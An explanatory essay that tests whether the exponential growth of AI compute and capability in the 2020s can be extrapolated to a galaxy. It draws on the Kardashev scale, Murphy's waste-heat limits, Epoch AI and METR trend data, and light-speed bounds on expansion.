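# Can the growth of AI compute and capability in the 2020s be extrapolated to the scale of a galaxy?

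## What does it mean to extrapolate AI growth to a galaxy?

AI compute is the amount of computation used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. It has grown exponentially through the 2020s, and several measures of AI capability have risen with it. Some technologists extrapolate these trends to a future in which computing machinery fills the solar system and then the Milky Way. Extrapolation assumes that whatever produced a trend will continue to produce it beyond the last data point. That assumption is usually reasonable for the next year, but expanding across a galaxy would take far longer than the trend has been observed. The modern record of AI growth covers less than two decades, and light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way.

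Astronomers tried to extrapolate growth in energy use to the scale of a galaxy in the 1960s. Their work provided the measure that people still use for technology on this scale, and some good reasons to distrust such extrapolations.

### Growth and how to count it

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. If it starts at 1 and doubles each year, it reaches 1,024 after ten years and passes a million after twenty, whereas adding 1 each year would bring it to only 21 after twenty years. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the axis represent equal factors, exponential growth is a straight line, so it can be extrapolated by extending the line with a ruler.

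The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double. At a yearly growth rate g, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or about 70 years at 1%, 35 years at 2%, and under eight months for something that triples every year. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. An increase from 1,000 chips to 1,000,000 is three orders of magnitude, or about ten doublings.

AI computation is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and 10,000 such chips running for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵. The computation used in one training run, the capacity of the chips sold in a year and the capacity of all the chips installed in the world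 are separate quantities that grow at different rates. A laboratory can make its largest training run ten times bigger in a year when the world's stock of chips only doubles, by giving that run a larger share of the stock. It cannot do this for long, because a run cannot use more chips than exist.

Software improves as well. If a new training method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, each FLOP achieves as much as three did before. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better software since some reference date, so a run with ten times the FLOP and threefold better software has thirty times the effective compute. Only the tenfold increase in FLOP takes more chips, running time or electricity. This distinction matters when estimating how much of a galaxy the growth would use up.

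Many growth processes follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and flattens at a ceiling. Take one that starts at 1, roughly doubles each period at first, and has a ceiling of 1,000. After five periods it reaches 31, compared with 32 for a pure exponential. After ten periods the figures are 506 and 1,024, and after fifteen they are 970 and 32,768. The increase per period peaks at the inflection point, which comes at half the ceiling, here around the tenth period. Someone with data from only the first five periods would struggle to tell the two curves apart.

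### Kardashev's scale and Kardashev's extrapolation

In 1964 the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published *Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, which considered how powerful a signal another civilization might be able to send. He sorted civilizations by their energy use. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) reprints the definitions. A Type I civilization was near Earth's level at the time, using about 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilization could harness the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and a Type III civilization had energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

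By that definition humanity was already Type I in 1964. Later writers changed the definition, and Type I now usually means a civilization that commands about as much power as its planet receives in sunlight. The American astronomer Carl Sagan made the scale continuous in the 1970s. In its now common form, a civilization using P watts has the rank K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10. *Elon Musk's plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s*, by the CNN journalist Jacopo Prisco, cites a 2023 estimate of 0.7276 for humanity and a projection of 0.7449 by 2060. Because the scale is logarithmic, that increase means using about 50% more power.

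Kardashev used extrapolation to defend the seemingly absurd idea of a civilization running on 10²⁶ watts. He assumed that energy use grows by 1% a year and found that humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800. His arithmetic is right, since the Sun's output is 14 orders of magnitude above his figure for 1964, and 1% annual growth closes that gap in roughly 3,240 years. The physicist Freeman Dyson had used the same rate in 1960, when he proposed that an advanced civilization might surround its star with energy collectors. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* retells the argument that 3,000 years of such growth multiplies a civilization's needs by about 10¹² (strictly, nearer 10¹³), far beyond what one planet can supply.

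The dates depend almost entirely on the growth rate, which was close to a guess. Another astronomer of the period, Sebastian von Hoerner, used 7% a year, based on the data then available. Growth has since slowed to around 2%, as Haqq-Misra and colleagues note in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024). *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) recalculated the date for matching the Sun's output, using energy data from 1980 to 2007. Allowing for the variation in yearly growth, the result ranged from the year 2873 to the year 21272.

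More data has done little to narrow this uncertainty. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) fitted curves to world energy use from 1965 to 2024, when it rose from about 5 to about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is 10¹² watts). The best exponential grows by 2.01% a year, double Kardashev's assumption, and would reach the Sun's output in some 1,500 years. A straight line that adds about 0.24 terawatts a year fits the sixty points equally well, but would take 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Gurovich presents the result as a falsification of the 1% model. That seems too strong, since Kardashev meant 1% as a conservative figure for growth over millennia, which sixty years of data cannot test. The equal fit of the two curves is more useful, because it shows that six decades of decent data leave the date uncertain by a factor of about a trillion.

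Kardashev, who invented the scale, did not expect exponential growth to continue until it reached the Galaxy. He returned to the subject in a chapter for a Soviet collection, published in Russian in 1969 and in English as Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971). He calculated that at 4% growth a year, humanity's energy use would pass the Sun's output in 800 years and the Galaxy's in 1,500. Within 2,000 years, civilization would have used the mass of more than ten million galaxies. Over the same period, scientific information, which he took to be growing by 10% a year, would exceed the number of atoms in the universe. Since none of this can happen, he called exponential growth "a transient phase". Even a civilization that spreads at the speed of light takes in new matter and energy at a rate that grows only with the square of the time elapsed, and exponential growth eventually exceeds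 that rate. He put the remaining exponential phase at about 1,000 years, which is less than the 1,500 he had calculated it would take to reach the Galaxy's output.

### The sizes of a planet, a star and a galaxy

The table gives the comparison's reference points in watts. It also shows how far each is above humanity's energy use in 2024 and how long 2% annual growth would take to reach it.

| Reference | Power (watts) | OOMs above 2024 | Doublings from 2024 | Years at 2% a year |
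|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity, 2024 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 3.9 | 13 | 460 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 13.3 | 44 | 1,500 |
| 100 billion Sun-like stars | 4 × 10³⁷ | 24.3 | 81 | 2,800 |

The last row is a round number. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, but most are dimmer than the Sun, and estimates of its total light run from about 1 × 10³⁷ to 3 × 10³⁷ watts. The discrepancy hardly matters for exponential growth, because a factor of four is only two doublings out of 81. The galaxy's disk is about 100,000 light-years wide. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometers.

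Even the planetary level, the nearest of these marks, is a long way off. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, projects that humanity will reach it around the year 2500 if the growth seen since 1975 continues. It treats projections to the stellar level and beyond as more speculative. Antong Zhang, who led the 2023 estimate of humanity's rank, told Prisco that on current trends reaching the planetary level would probably take millennia.

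All of these figures are for power, and the scale ranks a civilization that wastes its energy the same as one that uses as much for computation. Converting power to compute also requires knowing how efficient the machines are. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, each watt yields 10¹² FLOP/s. Compute can therefore grow for a while without any growth in energy use, as long as the machines keep getting more efficient.

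### Three claims that people run together

The Kardashev scale, which comes from astronomy, has recently begun to appear in business plans. In January 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would serve as data centers in orbit. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". Fortune (2026) quotes the commercial reason given in the filing, "the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI". The step would be small, because even if every satellite ran on a full megawatt, together they would use 10¹² watts, a twentieth of what humanity uses now and more than 14 orders of magnitude less than the Sun's output. The inventor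 Ray Kurzweil, known for a "law of accelerating returns" in technology, went further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he argued that intelligence would spread out from Earth until it had turned the matter and energy of the universe to computation.

Anyone who gets from today's AI curves to a picture like that is relying on some mixture of these claims:

- Today's growth rate persists.
- Computing eventually reaches a galactic scale, at whatever pace.
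- Capability rises in step with compute.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out that the Kardashev scale joins growth in energy use to growth in the space a civilization occupies, and that later authors often assumed the two must go together. In ten scenarios that Haqq-Misra and others had developed earlier for Earth a thousand years from now, the two often don't go together. Several of the civilizations draw resources from as far out as Neptune or beyond, yet only one of the ten uses more energy than the Type I threshold. The scenarios carry no probabilities, so they are of little use for predicting what will happen, but they make it hard to assume that the two kinds of growth must occur together.

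Measurements of recent AI growth are most relevant to whether the growth rate will persist, but even on that question they support only a limited forecast. In his introduction to the volume containing Kardashev's chapter, the astrophysicist S. A. Kaplan wrote that an extrapolation is valid for at most about as long as the record behind it, and usually for much less. As examples of ignoring this limit, he cited extrapolations from his day in which the world's population became infinite between 2020 and 2030 and the volume of scientific information did so around 1980. His rule is crude, and people can reasonably argue about whether fifteen years of AI data justify a forecast of five years or thirty, but the data don't justify a forecast of thousands of years.

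Galactic computing could still arrive even if the growth rate collapsed. If humanity's energy use grew by only 0.01% a year, it would match the output of 100 billion Suns in about 560,000 years, which is brief for a galaxy more than ten billion years old. Chip sales in the 2020s provide almost no evidence about whether that will happen. The relevant evidence concerns what physics allows, whether a civilization survives long enough, and whether it would want to compute on that scale. Jason Wright, an astronomer at Penn State University, told Prisco that capturing all the Sun's power would take more material than the whole asteroid belt contains, and that it is neither a realistic nor a desirable goal. He objects to the goal itself, so his objection would stand even if AI compute kept growing at its present rate for another twenty years.

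The two claims are linked in one way. A growth rate that never fell would eventually require a galaxy's worth of energy, because efficiency cannot improve forever. But the evidence supports only a few more years of growth at the current rate, which would not require that much energy.

A galaxy full of computers might be less capable than its size suggests. Imagine a test on which AI systems gain ten points for every tenfold increase in compute. A civilization using a galaxy's energy would have about 2 × 10²⁴ times as much as humanity uses now. If its machines were as efficient as ours and it spent the same share of energy on computing, compute would grow by the same factor, but the score would rise by only about 240 points. How large an improvement that is depends on what ten points are worth, and capability has no natural unit, as power has the watt. Better software can also raise capability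 without extra hardware. Similarly, Haqq-Misra and colleagues suggest that general AI might improve efficiency so rapidly that a civilization could keep developing without an exponentially growing supply of energy. AI would then become steadily more capable while humanity barely moved up the Kardashev scale.

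## How fast have AI compute and capability grown in the 2020s?

Most of the published figures on AI's growth come from two research groups. Epoch AI tracks chips, training runs and benchmark scores, while METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. The growth rates they currently report range from about 2.5-fold to about tenfold a year, depending on the quantity measured. Over a decade, the lower rate multiplies a quantity by about 10,000 and the higher one by ten billion, so any extrapolation depends heavily on which rate it uses.

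### Training runs and chip sales

The compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on November 5. The largest training runs now use roughly 10,000 times as much compute as those of 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the annual growth rate. Over six years, growth at the top of that range yields 11 times as much compute as growth at the bottom. Other measures of compute have grown more slowly.

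| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of a frontier training run | 5× | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data center | 3.3× | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| Capacity of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | since 2023 |

Chip sales matter most for a long extrapolation because every training run needs existing chips, and growth in those sales has already slowed. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chip, quarterly additions of computing power grew about sixfold. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the doubling time has gone from under five months to nine. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip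 generations. Growth can also change sharply from one quarter to the next. For example, Epoch AI estimates in its *Data Insights* that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

At present rates, the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips doubles every year. If that share started at 1%, it would reach 100% in under seven years, and after that the largest run could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

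Training runs still have some room to grow. When Epoch AI published its interval, the largest known run was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known data center in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Running for 100 days at a third of that speed, it would deliver about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight or nine times what Grok 4 took. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data center in September 2024 had the capacity of only 100,000 H100s. The next doubling may take longer, though. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and if no other site passes Colossus 2 before then, the record will have taken at least ten months to double.

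Epoch AI attributes the growth in training compute to developers using more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. The cost of a training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the growth has come from spending more money and one quarter from cheaper computation. This split is approximate because the price trend starts in 2023 and is uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

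The same division gives the growth in spending on chips. If the capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year, only half the growth in what developers spend on a single large run.

An earlier Epoch AI study found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while their cost doubled every 13 months. The newsletter Superintelligence, in *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, reports that the number of chips in these machines rose 1.6-fold a year, so the remaining 1.6-fold came from faster chips. Training runs grew twice as fast as the machines. This must be partly because runs became longer, along with fuller use of each machine and runs spread over several sites. Developers can lengthen runs only so far, because newer chips and methods will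 overtake a model that takes years to train before it is finished.

Counting FLOP also misses some of the improvement. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, partly because newer chips are better suited to running agents than a comparison of FLOP would show. Better algorithms add further gains, which none of the rates in the table include.

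### The Epoch Capabilities Index

AI capability is harder to measure than the number of chips. The usual measure is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but models soon answer nearly all the questions correctly, and their scores no longer show which model is more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many benchmarks. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, Epoch AI can statistically estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model on a single scale.

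Epoch AI describes that scale as arbitrary. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Like chess Elo ratings, the scale has no maximum. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 70% of the gap between those two models each year.

The starting date is when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the earliest reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI scores o1-mini at about 137, with a 90% interval of 133 to 138. Two years at 14 points a year would bring that to 165, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166 in September 2026. Models without this kind of reasoning have gained only about 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis of the whole frontier, Epoch AI found that growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 points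 a year to about 15, but warned that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

A gain of 14 points a year is linear growth, although people often cite the ECI as evidence of exponential progress. According to a rule of thumb in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technologist Ramez Naam, each doubling of METR's time horizon has accompanied a gain of about five ECI points. Fourteen points a year then corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or about sevenfold annual growth in the time horizon. The same models can therefore show linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon over the same months.

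The faster pace since 2024 may not extend to everything AI does. Epoch AI examined several capability measures and found a clear acceleration, but mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earns a reward, works best on such tasks. METR estimates that the pace has picked up again at one company, with Anthropic's internal version of the index rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

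### How METR builds a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR first times software engineers on tasks with written instructions, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores their submissions. Usually about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no usable human times, so their lengths are expert estimates.

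AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR records only whether they succeed and ignores how long they take. For each AI it fits a logistic curve, which relates the probability of success p to the task's length t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For example, if α = 6 and β = 1, with time in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The AI would succeed on 73% of tasks half that long and 27% of tasks twice that long, and its horizon at 80% success would be about 25 minutes.

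METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The logistic fits don't use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential trend is a finding about the models, not an assumption of the method. METR still chose to fit a straight line, however, and Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four curves that fit the data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

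In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. By November 2026 the doubling time was 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizons of the best public models had grown from about an hour to as much as 27 hours.

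METR changed both the tasks and the years it was fitting, so its estimates don't by themselves show that progress doubled its pace in those twenty months. In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, dropping 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human completion times for only five of those 31. The doubling times, in days, were as follows.

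| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The entry for all years under the newer suite reuses the old estimates for the earliest models, which METR did not retest. In the later periods, changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend line steeper.

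The choice of period affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that METR's January data already gave for models since 2024. Progress on these tasks probably sped up, but the speedup seems to have begun around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The two headline figures are not evidence of another speedup since March 2025.

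### Testing the measure

By early 2026 the best models were completing nearly all of METR's tasks, which left few hard ones for estimating their time horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's staff called the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimates had also become more sensitive to small statistical choices. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. The suite introduced in November has longer tasks, which should help, although longer tasks are also the hardest to time with real people.

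METR bases its time horizons on how long tasks take people, and its calculation treats those times as exact. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, since the people who succeed at a task tend to be those who find it quick. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. At the latest growth rate, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by a little over four months.

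An error that grew with task length would change the estimated growth rate of time horizons. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, but could not test this without more data. If METR did, the long tasks would take an ordinary engineer longer than its figures suggest, and horizons have grown faster than it reports.

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned a different assumption, that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AIs, and their curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with length except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one could therefore take much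 less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The two methods nearly agree for the strongest models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. Their result matters more for the future, because the longest tasks in the data take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. It could level off again, which would make horizons jump, or rise steeply, which would make them appear to stall.

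### Benchmarks and real work

There is a separate dispute about whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, Naam compared the benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about agents doing research tasks for their own staff. He puts the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's data were about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

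People had expected some gap, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist working on familiar code might finish up to ten times sooner. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. If the gap stayed constant, real work would be only 18 months behind the benchmarks, the time 33-fold growth (five doublings) takes at METR's latest rate. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success, which grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmarks.

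OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from the same month, allows a rough check. Between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month, crosses 50% success at a task length of about 50 minutes in March and about two and a quarter hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months.

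At 80% success, however, the same curves show hardly any growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie far below the task lengths used to fit it. Still, they suggest how Naam can find near-stagnation in a period when OpenAI's agents doubled their success on long tasks. METR (2026) had explained part of the problem in January: the horizons at both thresholds come from a single logistic curve. Better results on very long tasks can flatten that curve and so lower an AI's 80% horizon, even if it has become no worse at short tasks. Staff may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would keep down the success rate at every task length.

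Length is only part of what makes real tasks difficult. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users. METR's tasks also leave out several common difficulties. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list: a program must be able to score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. These omissions are a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any job that takes 27 hours. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, given how quickly success on OpenAI's internal tasks rose over the same period.

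METR has begun testing models on work that calls for judgment, and they do worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do report improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but there is no doubling time for it yet. The tenfold yearly growth therefore describes well-specified tasks, mostly in software, with answers that a program can check.

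### The length of the record

METR's series starts in 2019, and Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate for training compute starts in 2020. The ECI goes back to December 2021, though its early scores are very uncertain, and chip sales have grown at their current rate only since 2024. Kaplan's rule is that a trend can be extrapolated for at most about as long as it has been recorded. Under that rule, we could extrapolate the growth in training compute into the early 2030s at most, and the current growth in chip sales to about 2029.

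The makers of each capability scale chose its unit, whereas a FLOP will be the same operation in a thousand years. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability directly, as a number with no connection to human time. When they rescaled and shifted these numbers, the results matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly. Progress that is exponential in hours is therefore close to linear in ability, much as it is on the ECI, and we can't tell from the data which scale is the true one.

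People can picture a time horizon measured in hours, but only over a limited range. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year comes to 80,000 hours. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would pass that in about three and a half years, in the spring of 2030. Tasks at the horizon would then take longer than a career, so no one person could be timed doing them.

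## How soon would these growth rates need a galaxy, and could anything get there in time?

If energy use grew by a few percent a year, humanity would need a whole galaxy's output within a few thousand years. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, published the best-known version of this calculation in 2011 on his blog, Do the Math. US energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy lowered the rate to 2.3%, at which energy use rises tenfold every century, and applied it to the whole world, starting from 12 terawatts.

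Murphy then calculated how long solar energy could meet this growing demand. Solar panels with 20% efficiency on all the world's land would yield about 7,000 terawatts, enough for 275 years of growth. Perfect panels would allow another 70 years, and covering the oceans as well would add 55, so after 400 years demand would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface. Collectors surrounding the Sun would suffice until about year 1,350, though Murphy notes that a shell only 4 millimeters thick, at the distance of Earth's orbit, would take as much material as the whole Earth contains. The Milky Way's 100 billion stars offer 11 orders of magnitude more energy than the Sun alone. Because demand grows tenfold each century, they would support only another 1,100 years of growth, and humanity would be using the whole galaxy's output in about 2,450 years.

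Nuclear fusion would not avoid the problem, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people release a power P from a source other than sunlight, the surface warms to roughly

T = T₀ (1 + P/A)^¼

where T₀ is today's average of about 288 kelvin and A is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Water boils at 373 kelvin, which the surface would reach when P was 1.8 times A. At 2.3% growth that takes a little over 400 years. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy adds that the surface would be as hot as the Sun's within about 1,000 years.

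Life would become difficult much sooner. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) takes 12 degrees of warming as roughly the most that people could physically survive across the planet. Waste heat alone would cause that much warming at 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts, which energy use growing 2% a year would reach around 2370. Switching entirely to solar power would delay this by only about 60 years, because dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

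Murphy returned to the calculation in a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*. According to UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*, he started from 18 terawatts this time and found that humanity would need the Sun's whole output in 1,300 years, and that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point in just over 400. The starting figure was 50% higher than his earlier one, but the dates hardly changed, because at this rate energy use grows by 50% in less than 18 years.

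He does not present this as a forecast. In the original post he called his assumptions "deeply flawed" and raised the main objection, that energy use need not keep growing once the population stops growing. He wanted to show that the growth people regard as normal has to end, and the waste-heat argument shows this for energy use on Earth. The argument gives the latest date by which growth must slow, but growth could slow centuries earlier for other reasons.

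### The same calculation for AI

The time for power use to grow from P₀ to P at a yearly rate g is

t = ln(P/P₀) / ln(1 + g)

Suppose AI uses 30 gigawatts, about the output of 30 large nuclear reactors, and its power use doubles every year. Both are round numbers chosen for illustration. AI would pass humanity's present energy use in a little over nine years and the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 22. It would need the Sun's whole output in about 54 years and that of 100 billion Suns in about 90.

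The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates, always starting from 30 gigawatts. The last column gives the number of stars that light leaving the Earth today could reach by the time AI needed the galaxy.

| Yearly growth in AI's power use | Years to the Sun's output | Years to 100 billion Suns | Stars within light's reach by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 23 | 39 | 1,000 |
| 2.5× | 40 | 68 | 5,000 |
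| 2× | 54 | 90 | 12,000 |
| 15% | 265 | 450 | 1.5 million |
| 2.3% | 1,630 | 2,740 | 95 million |

The top two rates are the recent growth rates of the compute used in frontier training runs and of the capacity of AI chips sold. Power use would grow that fast only if chips stopped becoming more efficient. At a doubling every year, a thousandfold gain in efficiency delays the dates by only ten years and a trillionfold gain by only 40, and physical limits cap the total gain. The starting figure matters even less, since an error of a factor of ten would move every date in the yearly-doubling row by a little over three years.

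The 15% rate is an estimate from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) of how fast AI's electricity demand has grown over the past five years. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, apply this rate to all of humanity's energy use, about 20 terawatts, and reach the Sun's output in about 200 years. But by their own figures, AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 50 gigawatts. Starting from 20 terawatts instead brings each of their dates forward by about 40 years. They call the move to energy on a stellar scale "a looming engineering necessity", but it is necessary only if demand keeps growing at the rate they assume, and they list several things that could slow that growth, including the price of electricity.

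The more serious difficulty, shown in the last column of the table, is that even light could not reach enough stars in time. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year near the Sun, so about 12,000 lie within 90 light-years. AI that doubled its power use every year would need 100 billion stars after 90 years, about eight million times as many as light could have reached. Slower growth leaves more time to travel, but even at Murphy's 2.3%, light would have reached less than a thousandth of the galaxy's stars by the time humanity needed them all.

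Mullan and Haqq-Misra find the same contradiction. They calculate that if humanity's energy use grew 2.6% a year, it would match the Sun's output in 3140 and the galaxy's in 4030, which leaves 890 years to take over a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. They call this impossible and conclude that growth in energy use would have to slow enough to make the interval 1,000 to 10,000 times longer.

Travel time limits how fast power use could grow. The Sun lies about 26,000 light-years from the galaxy's center, so the far edge of the disk is some 75,000 light-years away. Even at the speed of light, reaching it would take some 75,000 years. To go from 30 gigawatts to the output of 100 billion Suns in no less than that time, power use could grow by an average of at most 0.08% a year. With ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the maximum is 0.008%.

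### How fast an expanding civilization can grow

Suppose that people or machines spread out from the Earth in every direction at a constant speed v. After t years they have reached everything within a distance vt. If there are ρ stars in each cubic light-year, the number within reach is

N = (4/3) π ρ v³ t³

The yearly increase, dN/dt, is three times N divided by t. As a fraction of the total, then, the growth rate is

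(dN/dt) / N = 3/t

Faster ships and a higher density of stars both increase the number of stars reached, but neither changes the percentage by which that number grows each year. That percentage is 3% a century after departure and 0.3% after a thousand years. The same holds for matter, energy or anything else spread evenly through space.

The Milky Way is a disk about 1,000 light-years thick near the Sun. A sphere expanding from the Sun at the speed of light becomes wider than that after about 500 years, and from then on it can gain new stars only around its rim. The number of stars within reach then grows with the square of time, and the growth rate falls to 2/t, where t is the number of years since the expansion began. After 10,000 years, the growth rate is 0.02% a year.

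Of the growth rates in the table, 2.3% a year exceeds 3/t once the expansion has lasted about 130 years. Yearly doubling exceeds it after 4.3 years, growth of 2.5-fold a year after 3.3 years, and fivefold growth after less than two. These figures use continuously compounded rates, such as 69% a year for yearly doubling. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so a civilization already using everything within its reach could not keep doubling every year for much longer than it takes to get there.

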